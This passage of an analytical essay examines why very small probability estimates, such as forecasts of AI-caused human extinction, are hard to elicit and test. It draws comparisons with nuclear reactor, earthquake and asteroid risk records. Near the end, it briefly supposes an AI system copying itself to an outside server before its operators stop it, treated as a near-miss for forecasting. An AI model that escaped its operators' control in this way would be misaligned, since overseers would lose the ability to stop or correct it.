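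The follow-up both changed the response format and added the examples, so its results don't show which change lowered the answers. The odds format alone might have lowered them, since people mostly see percentages in things like election forecasts and odds like "one in several million" in lotteries. The examples may also have acted as anchors, pulling answers towards the numbers they contained. To look into this, the institute ran another survey without the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger says they could be badly miscalibrated, or they could just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, "1 in 30 million" would be closer to a way of saying "very unlikely" than to a numerical estimate.

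A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to four groups, each seeing either percentages or odds, with examples of either rare or common events. One group would read that the chance of dying from lightning is 0.0003%, and another that it is 1 in 300,000.

### Why small chances are hard to report

People tend to ignore a very unlikely event until somebody asks about it, and then give it too much weight. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the popular idea that measuring something disturbs it. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes a similar split, in which people overestimate rare events when they state probabilities but give them too little weight when they make the same choice repeatedly. Relying on small samples helps to explain the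 neglect, because someone who has run a 1% risk 20 times has an 82% chance of never having seen it go wrong. Just after a suicide bombing, people in a field study thought the risk had fallen but behaved more cautiously. It isn't clear whether a tournament should treat people's stated estimates or their behavior as their belief.

People also give an event more weight if they can easily think of examples of it. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder suspect who said that a DNA match was a coincidence. They took this claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match. For example, if one person in a million has the profile, jurors may dismiss a "0.0001%" chance of a coincidental match but hesitate when they think of five matching people in a city of five million. Karger recalls giving XPT participants about three pages on what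 an AI-caused catastrophe meant, which may have made it easier to imagine.

Near zero, errors also have more room to go up than down. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.1% but states a number that is off by half a percentage point, that number must be 0.6%, because a probability can't be negative. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect and notes that the reluctance to give extreme answers can carry over into group averages.

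Averages have another weakness when answers span many orders of magnitude. If 99 people say one in 30 million and one person says 10%, the average is 0.1%, almost all of which comes from that one person's answer. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts make huge errors so often that an average may never converge, however many experts are added. The XPT's medians avoid this problem.

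Rounding is another source of error. The essay *Probabilities might be off by one percentage point* argues that people seldom think in units smaller than 1%. It suggests that most real-world probabilities could be off by about a point, a rule of thumb with little formal support. The experts' 3% would then mean anything from 2% to 4%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% anything from zero to 1.38%. Rounding matters even on ordinary questions. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes research in which forecasters' best guesses became significantly less accurate when rounded to the broad categories US intelligence analysts use, such as "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%.

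In the XPT, 31 of about 640 answers to four extinction questions were exactly zero, and 25 of those came from superforecasters, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. A zero may just mean "too small to bother with", but the log rule would score it as certainty that the event won't happen.

People can also judge an event to be less likely than the sum of the ways it could happen. Suppose ten European teams each have a 6% chance of winning a World Cup. The chance that one of them wins is 60%, but someone who has just read ten small numbers may give a lower figure. Psychologists call this the unlikelihood effect. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. They suspected that people had misread the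 numbers, not that seeing small numbers had lowered their estimates.

### Scales, comparisons and steps

People can handle tiny probabilities when they can calculate them. Four of the 2.6 million possible poker hands are royal flushes, so the chance of being dealt one is about 1 in 650,000. The remedies below are for cases where no such calculation exists.

*The Improbability Scale* proposes replacing small probabilities with their order of magnitude:

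improbability = −log₁₀(*p*)

On this scale, a certain event scores 0, being struck by lightning within a year scores 5.4 and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. The experts' 3% becomes 1.5 and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes 2.4. Rounding to the nearest whole number does less harm here, since it changes a probability by a factor of about three at most. But people might also drift towards the middle of a scale from 0 to 10, where a score of 5 means one in 100,000. The public's answers moved from 1.7 to 7.5 between the two surveys, so a new scale may not be neutral.

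Comparison with a known risk has improved at least one estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After learning that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000. Karger didn't know whether such comparisons help on average. In a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate small probabilities, but Karger wasn't sure the results would hold up.

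The death rate from lightning is a useful guide to the death rate from bee stings because both kill a fairly steady number of people each year. Human extinction caused by AI has no such base rate. Karger hopes to work up to it gradually by asking questions such as how likely lightning is to kill a random person 50 years from now, for which today's rate is still relevant but less reliable.

Commenters on Morris's post suggested other ways to break up the task. Stan Pinsent proposed that forecasters first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Vasco Grilo suspected that many people who forecast extinction are really picturing the death of 99% to 99.99% of humanity. The XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors means that 99.99994% of people die, whereas a death toll of 99.99% would leave 800,000 alive. Grilo recommended also asking about the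 levels in between, and expected this to lower the extinction estimates.

Breaking an event into steps, as conditional trees also do, lets forecasters estimate several ordinary probabilities instead of one tiny one, but errors in those estimates multiply. For example, going from 800 million survivors to 8,000 takes five tenfold reductions. If each has a 50% chance of following from the last, the chance of all five is 3%; at 80% each, it is 33%. The method therefore helps little if a forecaster can't tell 50% from 80% on such unfamiliar questions.

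### Letting forecasters choose the cut-off

Organisers can also fix the probability and let forecasters choose the date or quantity. Instead of giving the chance of AI extinction by 2100, forecasters would name the year by which that chance reaches 1%. If the risk is the same every year, the experts' 3% implies 2048 and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies 2228. Most people find those dates easier to think about than the difference between two small percentages, and some evidence suggests that forecasts are more reliable in this format.

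Changing the format can still alter the answer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI researchers about when machines would reach various milestones. Some questions asked for the year by which an event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and others asked for its chance of happening within 10, 25 or 50 years. Consistent forecasters would describe the same probability curve either way, but the researchers' curves differed between the two formats on every prediction question. The survey's designers averaged the two sets of results.

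Asking directly about a small chance could produce an estimate that is too high, but asking for a full probability distribution may produce one that is too low. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) had people bid in an auction against a random opponent and found that reported beliefs can be more tightly clustered than the true distribution. If forecasters' distributions are also too narrow, an organiser who uses the tail to estimate the chance of a huge death toll could get too low a number.

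### Simulated worlds and coherence checks

Morris describes plans to test top forecasters in simulated worlds where the organisers know the true probabilities. The organisers might run a model of epidemics a million times and find that 50 runs end in collapse, a chance of 1 in 20,000. Forecasters would study the model's rules and estimate the chance of collapse. If one said 1 in 10,000 and another said 1%, the organisers would know immediately that the first estimate was twice the true figure and the second was 200 times it, without needing hundreds of resolved questions. This practice could teach people to handle small probabilities, though it wouldn't teach them anything about AI.

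The institute also wants to check whether forecasters contradict themselves. Pinsent gives the example of someone who puts the chance of extinction from biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%. The organisers would point out that this makes natural pandemics 80% of the biological risk, and ask whether the forecaster believes that. Such a check would have caught the XPT forecasts that gave an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050.

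However, coherence is a weak test of accuracy. The public's median estimates are coherent in both formats because they make AI extinction less likely than extinction from any cause, at 2% and 5% in one format and one in 30 million and one in 15 million in the other. It would be more useful to show each person both of their answers and ask which one they meant.

### What a change of format does to a score

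Suppose two people have the same vague belief about a set of rare disasters. One is asked for percentages and writes 2% for each disaster, while the other is asked for odds and writes 1 in 5,000, which is a hundred times lower. If the true chance is 1 in 5,000, about 160 independent questions would on average produce a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of the person who gave odds. The tournament's organisers would conclude that this person was the better forecaster, even though the two differed only in the answer format they were given.

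The XPT's experts and superforecasters used the same form, so its format can't explain the gap between their estimates unless it affected the two groups differently. The format could still mislead readers about which group was right. If answering in percentages had inflated every estimate tenfold, the experts who wrote 3% would really believe 0.3%, and the superforecasters who wrote 0.38% would really believe 0.038%. If the true risk were 0.3%, the experts' belief would be exactly right, but the superforecasters would score better because their written estimate was closer.

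A defender of tournaments can reply that turning a belief into a number is part of the skill, since a government receives only the number. That is fair for ordinary questions, where forecasters see their results and learn how often events they call 5% likely actually happen, but nobody gets that feedback on extinction.

The unreliability of very small estimates can also be an argument for caution. Morris cites advocates of the precautionary principle who think that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. Pinsent objects that the errors are mostly overstatements, with people saying 0.001% when they mean something far smaller. We can't resolve this disagreement from the public survey, because it doesn't show which of the two answers was closer to what people believed.

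### Are trained forecasters less affected?

There are good reasons to expect so. Many of the XPT's experts had thought about these risks for years and arrived with a number in mind, and superforecasters use probabilities routinely. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, so answering in percentages didn't stop them from giving estimates as low as one in a million.

Their training wasn't designed for this, though. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, says it takes less than an hour a year and covers general subjects such as base rates, reference classes and making the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%.

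Experts have trouble stating probabilities too. In an experiment published in 1948, professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology overrated small chances and underrated large ones, as students did. The AI researchers surveyed in 2017 gave inconsistent answers about their own field. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that specialists in cancer of the oesophagus struggled with three established methods. When they marked probabilities on a line, they tended to space the marks neatly. The disease is so rare in the Netherlands that they found it hard or impossible to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, and they could barely conceive of the situations in questions based on lotteries. The researchers then designed a scale marked with both words and numbers, and the same specialists used it to give many probabilities quickly.

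The change of format lowered the public's estimate of the probability of AI extinction by 5.8 orders of magnitude. A much smaller effect could still change the XPT's results. If the same change lowered experts' estimates by a third as many orders of magnitude and superforecasters' by a fifth as many, their medians would drop to about 0.036% and 0.027%, and the eightfold gap between them would almost disappear.

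Karger said in 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute hadn't yet tried the odds format on superforecasters or domain experts. In 2025 the institute said that work on methods for improving low-probability forecasts was coming soon, but results for either group don't seem to have appeared.

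## Rare-event forecasts that have been checked in other fields

Engineers, seismologists and astronomers also forecast rare disasters. Some of these disasters have had enough chances to occur that people can compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

### Nuclear reactors

In a core-damage accident, a reactor's fuel breaks down so badly that its radioactive material could endanger the public if it escaped. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often this will happen. They trace every chain of failures they can think of, estimate how often each part fails and combine the numbers. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes an example from 1966, in which General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year. The company reasoned that three major subsystems would all have to fail and that each would fail only once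 in a hundred years.

This multiplication assumes that the subsystems fail independently. The Fukushima plant in Japan had 13 backup generators. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would have been about one in 100 billion. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) reports that assessments typically give rates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Manufacturers claim lower rates for new designs, such as one in two million for Westinghouse's AP1000.

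The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, put the world's operating experience at 20,551 reactor-years in January 2026. That should be ample for a rough test of whether accidents happen once in 10,000 reactor-years or once in 1,000. By the sample-size formula for likelihood ratios, reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 between these rates takes about 4,500 reactor-years on average if the lower rate is right, and about 2,100 if the higher one is. Over the whole record, the lower rate implies about two accidents and the higher one about 21.

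But people disagree about how many accidents there have been. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US nuclear regulator, lists estimates based on anywhere from three to 11 accidents. The table shows how much the count matters, assuming that no reactor has suffered core damage since Fukushima.

| Accidents counted | Total | Observed rate per reactor-year | Likelihood ratio |
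|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 6,900 | 110,000 to 1 for one in 10,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 5 | 1 in 4,100 | 1,100 to 1 for one in 10,000 |
| Plus two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany | 8 | 1 in 2,600 | About even |
| Plus two early US reactors and one at Chapelcross in Scotland | 11 | 1 in 1,900 | 930 to 1 for one in 1,000 |

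Each extra accident moves the ratio tenfold towards the higher forecast, so counting Fukushima as three accidents instead of one moves it a hundredfold. Raju counts three because the total operating time includes all three reactors. That is the right way to measure an average rate, but one tsunami wrecked all three, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. Raju leaves out experimental reactors, and including their accidents would require including their operating years too. The IAEA publishes no official list of core-damage accidents, and nobody had agreed on rules for counting them before they happened, as a tournament would with its resolution criteria.

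On every count in the table, the observed rate lies between the two forecasts. If the true rate were about one in 2,600, neither forecast would outscore the other on average, however long the reactors kept running. The record is much stronger evidence against the lowest forecasts. Indian officials gave a rate of one in ten million for the reactors at Kudankulam. Even counting Fukushima as a single accident, Raju finds a probability of about four in a trillion trillion that the worldwide rate is that low. This calculation assumes a constant rate, but Raju finds the forecast still implausible after allowing for large improvements in safety.

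Siu and colleagues object that such calculations treat reactors as interchangeable across countries and decades. Recent US assessments give an average core-damage risk of about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The country had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If that rate had applied throughout, the chance of at least one accident would have been 17%, so the US record alone is weak evidence against the estimate. Choosing a different group can make reactors look worse. Boiling-water reactors with containment buildings like Fukushima's had three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years, or one in about 630, but few people would have singled out that group if the tsunami had hit another kind of plant.

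A new reactor design has almost no operating record of its own. If the AP1000's estimated core damage risk of one in two million per reactor-year is right, it would take about 30,000 reactor-years of operation for the evidence to favour that figure over one in 10,000 by 20 to 1. A fleet of ten reactors would need 3,000 years.

Pumps and generators are more alike than whole plants, and there are many more of them. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates engineers assume for them generally agree with experience. Analysts also learn from near-misses, called precursors. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, explain that analysts enter the failures that occurred into a model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too. If 1,000 reactor-years produced 50 precursors, each with a 1-in-1,000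 chance of becoming a core-damage accident, the estimated rate would be one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, even if no accident had occurred. The US regulator analysed 24 potential precursors from 2024, according to Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*.

The last step still relies on the model, which may leave out the cause of the next accident. *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Zio, 2024) instead uses records of severe power losses at nuclear and other facilities, whatever their cause. Its estimate of core damage is 2 to 200 times higher than those in recent formal assessments.

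### Earthquakes

In a contest that began in 2006, seismologists agreed on the rules in advance and forecast how many earthquakes of each size would occur over five years in each small area of California and its surroundings. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) points out that testing models only on later earthquakes largely removes the worry that they have merely been fitted to past ones. The contest grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which compares models in several earthquake-prone countries. Its Italian experiment, launched in August 2009, received eighteen forecasts for the following five or ten years, according to *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010).

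The Californian contest covered 7,682 areas. Over the five years, 31 earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or above struck 22 of them. Those earthquakes were enough to rank the models, and the best one relied on the locations of past small earthquakes. But more than half of the 31 belonged to one sequence around a magnitude-7.2 earthquake near the Mexican border, so the 31 provided less evidence than independent events would have.

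According to *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024), the vast majority of areas and magnitude ranges have no earthquakes in tests over short periods. Such tests can still distinguish between models that disagree about where earthquakes will happen. If two models forecast the same total number, the evidence from the empty areas cancels out. If one model then gave an area a 1% chance of an earthquake and the other gave it 0.1%, an earthquake there favours the first model by ten to one.

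Forecasts of the largest earthquakes still can't be tested in practice. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. A region with six earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or above would therefore have one of magnitude 8 or above about every 170 years, if the pattern continued that far. Suppose a rival model gives the same forecasts up to magnitude 8 but assumes the local faults can't produce anything larger. Smaller earthquakes can't show which model is right, because both forecast them equally well. If the rival is right, about 500 years would have to pass without an earthquake of magnitude 8 or above before the evidence favoured it by 20 to 1. Testing ten similar regions together would reduce this to about 50 years, but only if the same limit applied in all of them.

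### Asteroids

Nobody has seen an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation hit the Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor nonetheless accept estimates of this risk in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, because astronomers can relate the energy of impacts to their frequency. If an object with the energy of 5,000 tonnes of TNT hits the atmosphere about once a year, and each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts eight times rarer, then an impact with ten million times the energy would happen about once every two million years.

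Five thousand years of recorded history without such an impact hardly test this forecast, because the chance of one in that time was only about 0.25% at the forecast rate. The estimate depends on how much rarer impacts become as their energy increases, and small errors in that factor compound. If impacts became six times rarer at each step up in energy instead of eight, the estimated interval between impacts of this size would be 280,000 years. If they became ten times rarer, it would be ten million years.

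Astronomers can narrow this range because they can also count large asteroids through telescopes and date the craters that earlier ones left on the Earth and the Moon. The forecast has passed several indirect checks, but only for how often impacts occur. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that the danger to humanity also depends on whether people could deflect the asteroid, and there is no comparable way to estimate that.

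### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Checking worked best in these fields when there were many comparable cases, a known relation between small and large events, and a stable process behind those events.

The number of cases determines how many events a forecast implies. A rate of one core-damage accident per 1,000 reactor-years implies about 21 by now, so a much smaller number would be strong evidence against that rate. The XPT experts' 3% for AI extinction by 2100 implies only 0.03 extinctions, too few to test the forecast in the same way. Treating each AI company or model as a separate case wouldn't help, because each would account for only a small share of the same 3%. The cases would also be far from independent, since a company can run millions of copies of one model, all with the same faults.

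Forecasters could try to extrapolate the risk of AI catastrophe from smaller AI harms, which are much more common. Titotal warns against relying on this kind of extrapolation, using the example of terrorism, where the data are much better. Researchers compiled more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the toll makes attacks rarer by the same factor. Extending this pattern to the whole human race gives a probability of three in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction within 50 years. Titotal advises against taking this figure very seriously, because the pattern holds over about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation extends it over another seven. The exponent, which sets how quickly attacks become rarer as death tolls rise, also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven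 orders of magnitude, that range changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

Titotal adds that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a good trend. Suppose there were 100 fatal AI incidents in a decade, and each tenfold increase in the death toll made them ten times rarer. The chance of an incident that killed all eight billion people would be about one in 80 million per decade. But with only 100 incidents, sampling error means the true chance could be anywhere from about one in 800,000 to one in eight billion. That range is too wide to settle the eightfold disagreement between the experts and superforecasters.

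More incidents would narrow the range, but they might be the wrong kind. A large asteroid differs from a small one mainly in size, whereas a fatal crash by a self-driving car is not a small version of an AI system escaping human control. Seismologists' methods could still be useful for moderate harms. Forecasters could predict the number of AI incidents of each size in each country and industry, and check their predictions within a few years. As with earthquakes, this would test the forecasts only up to the sizes that occurred.

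Even within one industry, small accidents can be a poor guide to large ones. Sornette and colleagues studied 99 nuclear incidents and accidents and found no significant change over time in the distribution of losses. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) used a larger database and found that the distribution had changed around 1980. Among accidents costing at least $20 million, the median damage fell from $283 million to $77 million, but extremely costly accidents became much more likely. Extrapolating from the earlier pattern would have given an accident in this group less than one chance in a billion of costing more than $10 billion, while the later pattern gives about 3%. Fukushima caused nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in the database.

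Near-misses might be more informative about AI risk than deaths. If an AI system copied itself to an outside server before its operators stopped it, analysts could treat this as a precursor and estimate the chance that it would have led to catastrophe. Reactor analysts can base much of that calculation on known failure rates for pumps and generators, but AI analysts have no comparable model. A run of similar near-misses could still test forecasts. If a worried forecaster gave each one a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe and a sceptic gave it 5%, five harmless outcomes would favour the sceptic by about 25 to 1. However, this evidence might not apply to a sixth system if it were far more capable than the first five.

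That reply raises the problem of stability. Reactors have changed too, and some experts have concluded that their risks are unknowable. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers find reliable patterns in losses even though people and companies learn from accidents. Wheatley's team had decades of data, so they could estimate how the accident rate had changed. However, Rose and Sweeting (2016) found little or no sign, depending on the database, that the industry had learned from past accidents.

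AI can change a great deal in a year. If the annual risk doubled every year for ten years, the first five years would contain only about 3% of the total, so getting through them safely would be little reassurance. Titotal objects on the same grounds to extrapolating from deaths caused by today's AI, since people are worried about future technology. The objection also applies to alarming records, because future systems could be safer than those that caused the recorded harm. US nuclear regulators similarly reject accident rates based on the worldwide record because they ignore later improvements to plants. Regulators can inspect those plants, which isn't yet possible with the AI systems of 2060.
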